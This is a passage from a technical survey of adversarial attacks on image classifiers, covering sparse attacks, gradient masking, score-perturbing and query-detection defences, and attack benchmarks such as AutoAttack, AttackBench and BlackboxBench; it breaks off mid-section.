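| MNIST, adversarially trained | 24 | 79.5%, 83.7% | 88.1%, 88.6% |
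| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 24 | 72.5%, 77.1% | 82.9%, 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ1 attacks | 50 | 45.7%, 73.0% | 58.3%, 76.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 100 | 89.3%, 99.7% | 94.2%, 100% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 100 | 45.9%, 78.8% | 48.8%, 77.3% |

With the smaller budget of passes, σ-zero was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per image on the ResNet-18 compared with 0.32 for Sparse-RS. Its lead in success rate was largest on ImageNet, where random search has the most components to choose from. Five times as many queries barely helped Sparse-RS on the XCiT. On the smaller images, longer runs helped Sparse-RS more than σ-zero, and Sparse-RS moved ahead on one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Cinà and colleagues name a different CIFAR-10 network as the only exception to σ-zero's lead, but Sparse-RS was also slightly ahead on a second MNIST network at 24 components, with 98.9%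 against 98.1%.

So gradients can be the better guide even for a norm that has no useful gradient, provided the attacker has white-box access. Estimating the gradient from scores works much worse, at least for the projected PGD attack that Croce and colleagues tested. That attack lost a quarter or more of its success rate and fell far behind random search. Cinà and colleagues say that Sparse-RS isn't a direct competitor, because it has to work without gradients.

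### The ranking changes with the unit

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) repeated the comparison with a limit on how many pixels each attack could change and 10,000 steps per attack. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. GRS is the paper's own attack.

| Network | Pixels | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 6.8% | 26.7% | 6.0% |
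| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 7.2% | 23.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 13.5% | 37.1% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 5.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 40.3% | 37.2% | 26.4% |

Sparse-RS beat σ-zero in all 13 CIFAR-10 tests, while σ-zero was ahead on four of the five ImageNet networks. The CIFAR-10 comparison is unfair to σ-zero, which minimises the number of colour values changed rather than the number of pixels. For example, it may change one colour value in each of 25 pixels when repainting 15 pixels completely would also work. With a limit of 20 pixels, that perturbation counts as a failure.

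Sparse-PGD is a fairer comparison for Sparse-RS because it is a white-box attack designed for pixel budgets. It outperformed Sparse-RS on some networks and did worse on others. The standard evaluation for this problem, sparse-AutoAttack (introduced in *Sparse-PGD*, 2024), therefore uses both families. It runs two versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each, and counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

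*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also measured how unreliable gradients are for these attacks. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but an ℓ0 attack may turn a pixel from black to white. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet. The gradient's signs were more useful for choosing a colour. On the robust CIFAR-10 networks, they picked the best of the eight extreme colours 26% to 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

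GRS uses the gradient only to propose changes. It swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does, but draws promising pixels more often and sets their colours from the gradient's signs. It keeps a swap only if the margin falls. In 17 of 18 main tests, GRS was at least as strong as the best single attack in sparse-AutoAttack. When GRS accepted every proposal, the attack was weaker, and robust accuracy was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

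A simple example shows why this check matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and a 20-pixel attack needs ten of them. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps only the helpful swaps needs about 300 steps on average to succeed. An attack that keeps every swap would succeed, on average, at most once in about 70 million steps.

### ℓ1 attacks and concentrated changes

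An attacker can also avoid the ℓ0 problem by limiting the perturbation's ℓ1 norm instead. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) describes the ℓ1 budget as the tightest convex hull of the ℓ0 budget, meaning the smallest set without gaps or dents that contains it. Gradient attacks can handle such a set easily, but it also includes perturbations that spread small changes over many components. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that the sparsity of the result depends on the optimiser as well as the norm.

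Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes to individual components. They fixed the ℓ1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any single component. They ran APGD, FMN and a third attack, SLIDE, on six ordinary networks. For each of the 18 combinations, they looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

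A cap of 32 brightness levels or less was enough in every case. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, partly because of the 95% rule. The largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed components, (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)², nearly tripled. This measure equals 100 for 100 equal changes and 1.96 for the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0). On an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of four levels reduced APGD's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%, although using the full budget at that cap means changing at least 1,275 components. A successful ℓ1 attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is vulnerable to changes in a few pixels.

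The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16 levels, APGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when it applied the cap at every step, but on 46.7% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its finished perturbations instead. The same change lowered FMN's success rate from 91.9% to 3.8%, because FMN's perturbations barely cross the decision boundary and almost any clipping restores the correct label.

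Adversarially trained networks gave less consistent results. On two XCiT networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks, APGD fell below 95% of its uncapped success rate at every cap tested. SLIDE reached the 95% threshold with a cap of 64 levels on the CIFAR-10 network and four levels on the ImageNet network, but its uncapped success rate on the ImageNet network was only 6%, compared with 21% for APGD.

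## Where each family fails: hidden gradients and disturbed queries

A defender can spoil the gradients that gradient-based attacks follow, or the scores that stochastic attacks compare, without making the model more robust. Many published defences have done this, often unintentionally.

### How a defence masks a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces gradient masking to three causes. A defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may change the input or the network at random for each query, so the gradient for one random draw misleads the attacker about the next. Or it may pass the input through a very long computation, where backpropagation multiplies so many derivatives that the result becomes extremely small or extremely large.

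Rounding the input can stop PGD while making a classifier easier to fool. Suppose a defender rounds both input components to whole numbers before applying the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), and the margin at the input (1, 1) is 5. A small change to either component doesn't affect the rounded input, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot take a step. But if the attacker lowers both components by slightly more than 0.5, they round to 0 and the margin drops to −2. Without rounding, the attacker would have to lower both by about 0.71 to change the classification.

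### Stand-ins and averages

To get past a step without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues run the defended model as usual on the forward pass. On the backward pass, they replace that step with a similar function that has a derivative. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Rounding barely changes an input, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. In the example, this gives the gradient (3, 4), and a single FGSM step of 0.51 succeeds. The forward pass has to keep the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement on both passes, the attack was much weaker or failed.

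Attackers counter randomness by averaging the gradient over several random draws at every step, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at random inside a 331-pixel frame. Its designers tested it against small fixed sets of size and position combinations and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. There are only about 12,500 combinations, and an attacker who samples a few at each step doesn't need to try them all.

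When a defence runs a long computation on each input, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the defence leaves unchanged. For example, if a defence replaces each input with the nearest image that a generative model can produce, the attacker looks for an adversarial example among the generator's images. The attacker can also use BPDA to skip the computation on the backward pass.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the defences.

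| Defence | Obstacle | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | step functions | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | non-differentiable and random steps | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | very long computation | 46% | 9% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two defenses instead trained the network on adversarial examples. The stronger of these kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

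Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoding masked the gradient, which weakened the attack used to generate training examples as well as the one used to test the network.

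### Signs that an attack has failed

A high robust accuracy can mean a robust model or a broken attack. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a broken attack:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
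- The attack sometimes fails even with no size limit.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of checking into six automatic tests.

| Failure | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | use BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | the loss varies by an average of 10% or more very close to the image | average over random copies |
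| Lost success | the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | return the best image |
| Unfinished search | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | take more or longer steps |
| Wrong target | the result fools a surrogate but not the defended model | attack the whole defence |
| Stuck search | the attack fails without a size limit | change the loss |

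Some of these failures come from programming mistakes. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-examined seven defences whose evaluations had known flaws, using 100 test images for each. The original attacks left robust accuracies between 32% and 85% on six of the defences, and 95% on the seventh, which used defensive distillation. After the team corrected the evaluations, none of the seven had a robust accuracy above 9%.

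Pintor and colleagues also applied APGD to six recent robust models and found that, with no limit on perturbation size, it failed on at least two of ten images for every model. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within a budget of 8/255, so their conclusion that all six evaluations are unreliable is too strong. They also acknowledge that a stronger attack might still succeed when no indicator has triggered, so passing the tests doesn't show that an evaluation is reliable.

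### Why AutoAttack includes a random search

The choice of loss can also decide whether an attack fails. Against the distilled network, APGD left robust accuracy at 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR, the loss that ignores the scale of the scores. Against a defence that detects and rejects suspicious inputs, cross-entropy did better, leaving 3% compared with 68% for DLR. An evaluator who doesn't know how a defence works is safer running several attacks.

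Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR, for 100 iterations on each of nine target classes.
3. A targeted version of FAB, the minimal-norm attack that moves along the decision boundary, also with nine target classes.
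4. Square Attack, for up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

Square Attack can test models with masked gradients. The RobustBench ranking also uses it to flag a model's evaluation as potentially flawed, which happens if Square Attack finds lower robust accuracy than the three gradient-based attacks.

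*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each attack contributes by adding them one at a time, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Three of the four models had adversarial training, while the fourth, a sparse ResNet-18, relied on masked gradients. The table shows the cumulative success rate.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | + APGD, targeted | + FAB | + Square Attack |
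|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Sparse ResNet-18, masked gradients | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

On the three adversarially trained models, the two versions of APGD accounted for nearly all the successful attacks. Square Attack broke no additional images but used about half of all the queries, because it runs on every image that the other attacks have failed to break. On the model with masked gradients, it added 11 percentage points to the success rate. FAB performed poorly partly because it only attacks images that have already survived APGD. The results suggest that an evaluator could drop Square Attack for models known not to mask gradients, but its main purpose is to test models for which this is not yet known.

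### Returning misleading scores

Random search depends on comparing the scores from one query with those from the next, and a defender can make that comparison unreliable without changing any predicted label.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all of a network's scores by a positive random number m, which they draw afresh for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but the ratio between any two class probabilities changes:

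pᵢ′/pⱼ′ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵐ.

Suppose the true class has probability 0.60 and its only rival 0.40. A change to the image that helps the attacker would shift these to 0.55 and 0.45. If m happens to be 0.5 for the first query and 5 for the second, the attacker sees the gap grow from 0.10 to 0.46 and discards the change.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 images from each dataset, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. They drew m uniformly from either a narrow range (0.5 to 10) or a wide range (0.5 to 1,000). Each cell gives the attack's success rate without the defence, then with the narrow range, then with the wide range.

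| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5%, 79.4%, 73.0% | 99.3%, 57.8%, 56.9% |
| Bandit | 100%, 25.7%, 1.6% | 99.6%, 54.2%, 27.5% |
| SignHunter | 100%, 18.8%, 17.9% | 100%, 24.5%, 21.4% |
| Square Attack | 100%, 59.9%, 43.1% | 100%, 59.6%, 48.5% |

With the wide range on ResNet-50, Square Attack's successes took an average of 14 queries, compared with 74 on the undefended network. Most of these successes probably came from the initial stripes and the first large squares, before the search could make much use of the scores.

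An attacker can respond by submitting each image several times and averaging the scores. On ResNet-18 with the narrow range, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 40% with one query per image to 55% with ten and 74% with a hundred. The attacker therefore needs many more queries and, even with a hundred per image, does not regain the original 100%.

An attacker may need fewer queries than averaging requires. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the model returns the scaled scores. DLR doesn't depend on scale, so one query gives the attacker the same DLR value with or without the defence. If the service returned probabilities, their logarithms would work equally well, unless a large m had rounded them to exactly 0 or 1. Dashtbani and colleagues relied on averaging in their adaptive tests, so the reported numbers may overstate the protection.

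They did break a rival defence, AAA, with a tailored attack called Pendulum. AAA bends the returned loss into a wave, so a search that always moves downhill gets trapped in a dip. Pendulum reverses direction whenever the search has made no progress for a set number of steps. This raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%, but also raised the average number of queries from 115 to 2,946.

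### A defence without randomness

Averaging repeated queries doesn't help an attacker if the defence always returns the same scores for the same image, as does the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. GCD computes how the network's scores respond to each pixel, then adjusts the returned probabilities so that their gradient points as far as possible from the true one. A nominal limit of 0.5 on the total change keeps the probabilities usable, and a final correction restores the predicted label if the adjustment has altered it. The extra computation adds about 15% to the time per query.

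The total change can exceed the limit. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25, probably because GCD rescales the probabilities and corrects the label after applying the limit.

The table compares success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with up to 1,000 queries per image. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.05 and the ℓ2 budget is 1.

| Attack | No defence | Random Logit Scaling | AAA | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
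| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

On an ImageNet transformer, GCD reduced the success rate of the ℓ∞ Square Attack from 97.9% to 33.8%, while AAA reduced it to 26.7%.

The paper attributes these results to the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the returned scores. But along ten Square Attack runs on CIFAR-10, this angle averaged only about 25 to 28 degrees, a cosine of about 0.9, and NES can succeed with estimates whose cosine is far lower. For very small random steps, the paper's theorem puts the minimum share of proposals the attack misjudges at the angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 15% here. An attack that judged 85% of its proposals correctly should still make good progress. The defence clearly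 works against these attacks, but the angle alone doesn't seem to explain why. Square Attack takes large steps, so the returned probabilities may also shift unpredictably between candidate images.

The adaptive tests of GCD are also weak. On the ImageNet transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 24.0% of images with ten-query averaging and 30.1% with the Pendulum method, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary attack. GCD returns identical outputs for repeated queries, so averaging ten of them wastes nine queries, and the failure of averaging is not evidence of robustness. A fairer test would use an attack designed around how GCD selects probabilities.

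### What the labels still reveal

Random Logit Scaling and GCD keep the predicted label of every input, so they leave the decision boundary unchanged. Every adversarial example for the original network also fools the defended one, and the minimal perturbation for each image is the same. An attacker who has the parameters can ignore the altered scores, run PGD or Carlini–Wagner on the underlying network, and submit the result.

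A label-only attacker doesn't need the parameters either. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't stop label-only attacks, but argue that these need thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens. That gap has since narrowed. The label-only DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of images against an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 within 1,000 queries. Against the same type of network defended by GCD, with the same query limit and ℓ∞ budget, the bandit attack succeeded on 35.7% of images and SignHunter on 20.2%. An attacker facing GCD would do better to use only the labels. The main experiments in both papers don't include label-only attacks.

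Defences that add random noise are a partial exception. Dashtbani and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to the input and found that it lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points, so the noise must have changed some predicted labels. Near the decision boundary, the same image can get different labels on different queries. This should disturb attacks such as HopSkipJump, which depend on locating the boundary precisely, although an attacker can again repeat each query and take the majority label.

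### Detecting a series of similar queries

A defender can also monitor queries for signs of an attack. Score-based and label-only attacks both submit long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing past queries and looking for this pattern. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), such a detector typically has four parts: the classifier, a method of summarising each query, a store of past queries and a similarity threshold. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the system can reject it or ban the account.

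*Blacklight* (2020) reports that the early detector worked only on small datasets and caught only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight instead computes a set of short codes, or hashes, for each query and counts how many match those of earlier queries.

Eykholt and colleagues measured how easily the attacks can be detected. They ran 100 trials of each attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 100 on an adversarially trained one. PGD needed an average of 7 queries on the ordinary network and 21 on the adversarially trained one, while Square Attack needed 63 and 72. They then added three detectors, each with a memory of 50 queries. The table gives the number of trials in which each detector caught the attacker before the attack succeeded.

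| Detector | PGD, ordinary | PGD, adversarially trained | Square, ordinary | Square, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance below 8/255 | 65 | 94 | 66 | 76 |
| Similarity hash | 51 | 87 | 83 | 92 |
| Blacklight | 59 | 93 | 76 | 87 |

The PGD figures matter less in practice because an attacker with the model's parameters can compute gradients on a private copy and submit only the finished image.

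The query counts also look too low. In a standard test with the same perturbation limit of 8/255, Square Attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 82.6% to 81.3%, but in these trials it succeeded every time. The simulation probably called the attack repeatedly, starting each call from the previous result and allowing another 8/255 of perturbation. If so, the final perturbations exceeded the limit, and an attack that stayed within it would need more queries and be easier to detect.

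### How attackers respond to detection

Attackers can respond by sending unrelated images between their queries, which pushes earlier queries out of the detector's memory. When Eykholt and colleagues inserted 35 rounds of unrelated images, Square Attack beat Blacklight in only 23 trials, up from 13. With longer gaps, its success rate approached 100%, because the detector stored only 50 queries. Their detectors checked one image per call to the attack, although each call could send several queries. Against a detector that checked every query, an attacker would need about 50 unrelated images between each pair of attack queries, so a 72-query attack would grow to about 3,600 queries. A detector with a larger memory would require even more.

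More sophisticated attacks make their queries look less alike. Chen and colleagues proposed an early version along with their detector. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes attacks that use the system's rejections to find how similar their queries can be without being detected, and adjust accordingly. Adding this method to six existing attacks raised their success rates against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Detectors that compare single pairs of queries offer little protection against such attacks, a weakness that *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also identifies.

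The defender could lower the similarity threshold, but then more ordinary users would trigger the detector. Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms when they ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, but these collections consist mostly of separate pictures and recordings. A security camera legitimately produces long series of almost identical frames, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) adds that a defender can reliably measure the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms only against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

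Detection also does nothing against an attacker who avoids sending similar queries. They can send ordinary, varied images, train a surrogate on the classifier's outputs and search for adversarial examples offline. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this gap but do not study defences against model theft.

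## Large benchmarks of attack quality and cost

Large benchmarks run many attacks under common rules. Most comparisons between attacks, however, appear in papers that introduce a new one. The new attack's designers choose the networks, the settings and the number of queries, so it usually performs best. For gradient-based attacks, large benchmarks mostly measure how small a perturbation an attack finds with a given amount of computation. For stochastic attacks, they mostly measure how often an attack succeeds within a fixed perturbation size and how many queries it needs.

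### AttackBench: one budget for every attack

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. The code came from six public libraries and from the attacks' designers. Each attack could make up to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. The team reports 815 experiments, but the runs they list add up to 650.

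The benchmark enforces the limit without editing any attack's code by putting each network inside a wrapper that counts passes. Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a correct classification on every forward pass and a zero gradient on every backward pass, so the attack keeps running but can make no more progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation, in case the attack returns a worse one.

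Cinà and colleagues score each attack against the best result that any attack in the benchmark achieved. For every image, they take the smallest perturbation that any of them found. These sizes give a curve of robust accuracy against ε, which falls to zero at some budget ε₀. An attack's optimality is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the network's accuracy on unperturbed images, A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

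If the smallest known perturbations for five images have sizes 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, then ρ is 0.8, ε₀ is 0.9, and A* is the average size, 0.38. If an attack finds sizes of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.2, the last one counts as 0.9 because the area stops at ε₀. A is therefore 0.40, and the optimality is 0.32/0.34, or 94%.

The score depends heavily on the hardest image, which determines ε₀. In this example, an attack whose perturbations were all twice the best known size would score 41%. If the best known perturbation for the hardest image had a size of 4 instead of 0.9, the same attack would score 91%. Two attacks with nearly equal scores can therefore differ considerably in typical perturbation size.

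### The leaders in each norm

The table gives the two best attacks for each norm, with their optimality averaged over the networks.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | targeted APGD, 98.1% |
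| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

Only σ-zero has a large lead. APGD does surprisingly well, even though as a fixed-budget attack it has to split its passes among ten runs with different values of ε. FMN never comes first, but it is in the top five in six of the eight rankings. Some of the benchmark's designers also developed σ-zero, DDN or FMN, though they have published the code so that others can check the results.

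Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues think these features help make an attack good. They did not test this by adding or removing the features one at a time, so the evidence is only correlational, although it fits the reasons for FMN's design.

The averages hide large differences between networks. One of the five CIFAR-10 networks has a defence that masks gradients. Under ℓ∞, a library version of FAB scored 0.6% on this network and between 96.6% and 98.4% on the other four. Under ℓ2, ALMA had the best score on an adversarially trained network, 98.4%, but scored only 37.6% on the network with masked gradients. An attack with a good average rank could therefore be a poor choice for a particular defence.

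### The same attack in different code

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, APGD's optimality is 90.9% with its designers' code and about 26% with the version in ART, a widely used library. ART's version starts from five random points for every perturbation budget ε, while the original starts from one. The extra starts use up the allowed passes through the model before the search reaches small values of ε.

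Other differences are harder to explain. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. But on CIFAR-10 the two versions' average scores were within a few points of each other, so the different losses probably don't fully explain the gap.

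The Brendel–Bethge attack found some of the smallest perturbations in earlier tests but is among the worst attacks in AttackBench, apparently because of the Foolbox library's code. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2, the Foolbox version averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it almost never reached the gradient steps that make the attack work. Its low rank is evidence about the software, and perhaps its default starting procedure, but is little evidence about the method.

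Some of the scores for failed attacks also look wrong. One library's version of APGD made a single forward pass on the undefended network and succeeded only on images that the network already misclassified. The formula should give it 0%, but the published score is 66.2%. The problem doesn't affect the top-ranked attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

The number of passes is also an imperfect measure of computing time. Under ℓ∞ on the undefended network, the original code for targeted APGD took 626 seconds to make 1,366 passes and scored 99.5%, while AdvLib's version took 169 seconds to make 1,262 passes and scored 99.4%. In the conference version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. Their results also give reason to check which implementation of an attack an evaluation used.

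### Ensembles against AutoAttack

No single attack matched the best result on every image, so Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to split a fixed number of queries among several attacks. They first ran every attack in their pool on 17 robust networks and recorded its progress. Their algorithm then starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds queries for whichever attack gives the largest gain in average optimality per query. It produces ensembles with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. These budgets do not include the initial runs.

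The ensembles were tested on 13 other networks in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, giving 39 pairs of network and norm. At the standard ε for each dataset and norm, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 28 pairs. The table shows the number of networks on which the ensemble left lower, equal or higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norm | Lower | Equal | Higher | AutoAttack's queries per image |
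|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 219 to 3,682 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 372 to 7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 4 | 8 | 192 to 6,691 |

Six of the 28 pairs are ties, so the overall figure somewhat overstates the ensemble's advantage. The ensemble was clearly stronger in ℓ2, where it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In ℓ∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

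The number of queries AutoAttack uses per image varies because it stops as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. The reported figures imply that an image takes about 190 queries if the first attack succeeds and about 9,800 if all four fail. The 12,000-query ensemble always uses more queries than AutoAttack run at a single ε, but it also gives robust accuracy at every other ε. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble still matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ2, but on only two in ℓ1 and four in ℓ∞.

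Scionis and colleagues also compared whole curves of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, and their ensemble did better by that measure. It matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. But AutoAttack gives only one point on the curve per run, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, they overstate robust accuracy and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The comparison at the standard ε doesn't have this problem.

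The curves matter more for ranking defences. When the team used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at different ℓ2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. Rankings also change with the norm. Ranked by the area under its curve, the defence that came first in ℓ∞ was 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2.

The main weakness of the ensembles is that every attack in the pool is white-box and gradient-based. Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Optimality cannot be used to detect this problem, because it compares each attack only with others in the same pool. If gradient masking impairs all of them, an ensemble can score close to 100% and still miss much smaller perturbations.

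### BlackboxBench: success within a fixed size

The largest comparison of black-box attacks is BlackboxBench, in which Zheng and colleagues tested 29 attacks that query the target and 30 that rely on transfer from a surrogate, all dating from 2017 to 2023. They ran targeted and untargeted attacks in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with 14,950 evaluations in total. They ranked the query-based attacks by success rate and by the average and median number of queries.

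MCG performed best overall among score-based attacks and CISA among label-only attacks. Both use surrogate models. In the main results, on an ImageNet ResNet-50, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four settings. PRGF, which also uses surrogates, came close to MCG. Among attacks without a surrogate, Square Attack was the best score-based random search, RayS was the best label-only random search, and SignHunter was the best score-based attack that estimates gradients.

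These rankings count only queries to the target, which is sensible when the target is a commercial service, because queries cost money and may attract attention. But an attack with a surrogate also runs forward and backward passes on the attacker's own computer, and someone has to train the surrogate first. MCG's lead over Square Attack therefore comes partly from using more resources. The two best attacks also use true gradients, though from surrogates rather than the target.

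Several label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump, minimise the size of the perturbation and have no natural stopping point. BlackboxBench tests whether they get the perturbation below a fixed size, and after how many queries. It also runs most attacks in both norms, including some designed for only one. An attack may therefore rank low because it was tested on a goal or norm it was not designed for.

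The rankings don't seem to depend much on the choice of images. Zheng and colleagues repeated tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image per class, and found similar results. Every type of attack needed more queries for images far from the decision boundary. The newer networks ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

### General-purpose optimisers

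An attacker can also use an optimiser not designed for images. Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven of these on one CIFAR-10 network and one ImageNet network. They included a classical evolutionary algorithm and four versions of differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack. Each optimiser kept a population of 500 perturbations and ran for up to 500 iterations, or 250,000 queries. The goal was to lower the true class's probability, with a penalty for the size of the perturbation.

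The table gives results for one setting of the penalty. Each cell lists the success rate, then the average point at which successful attacks first fooled the network.

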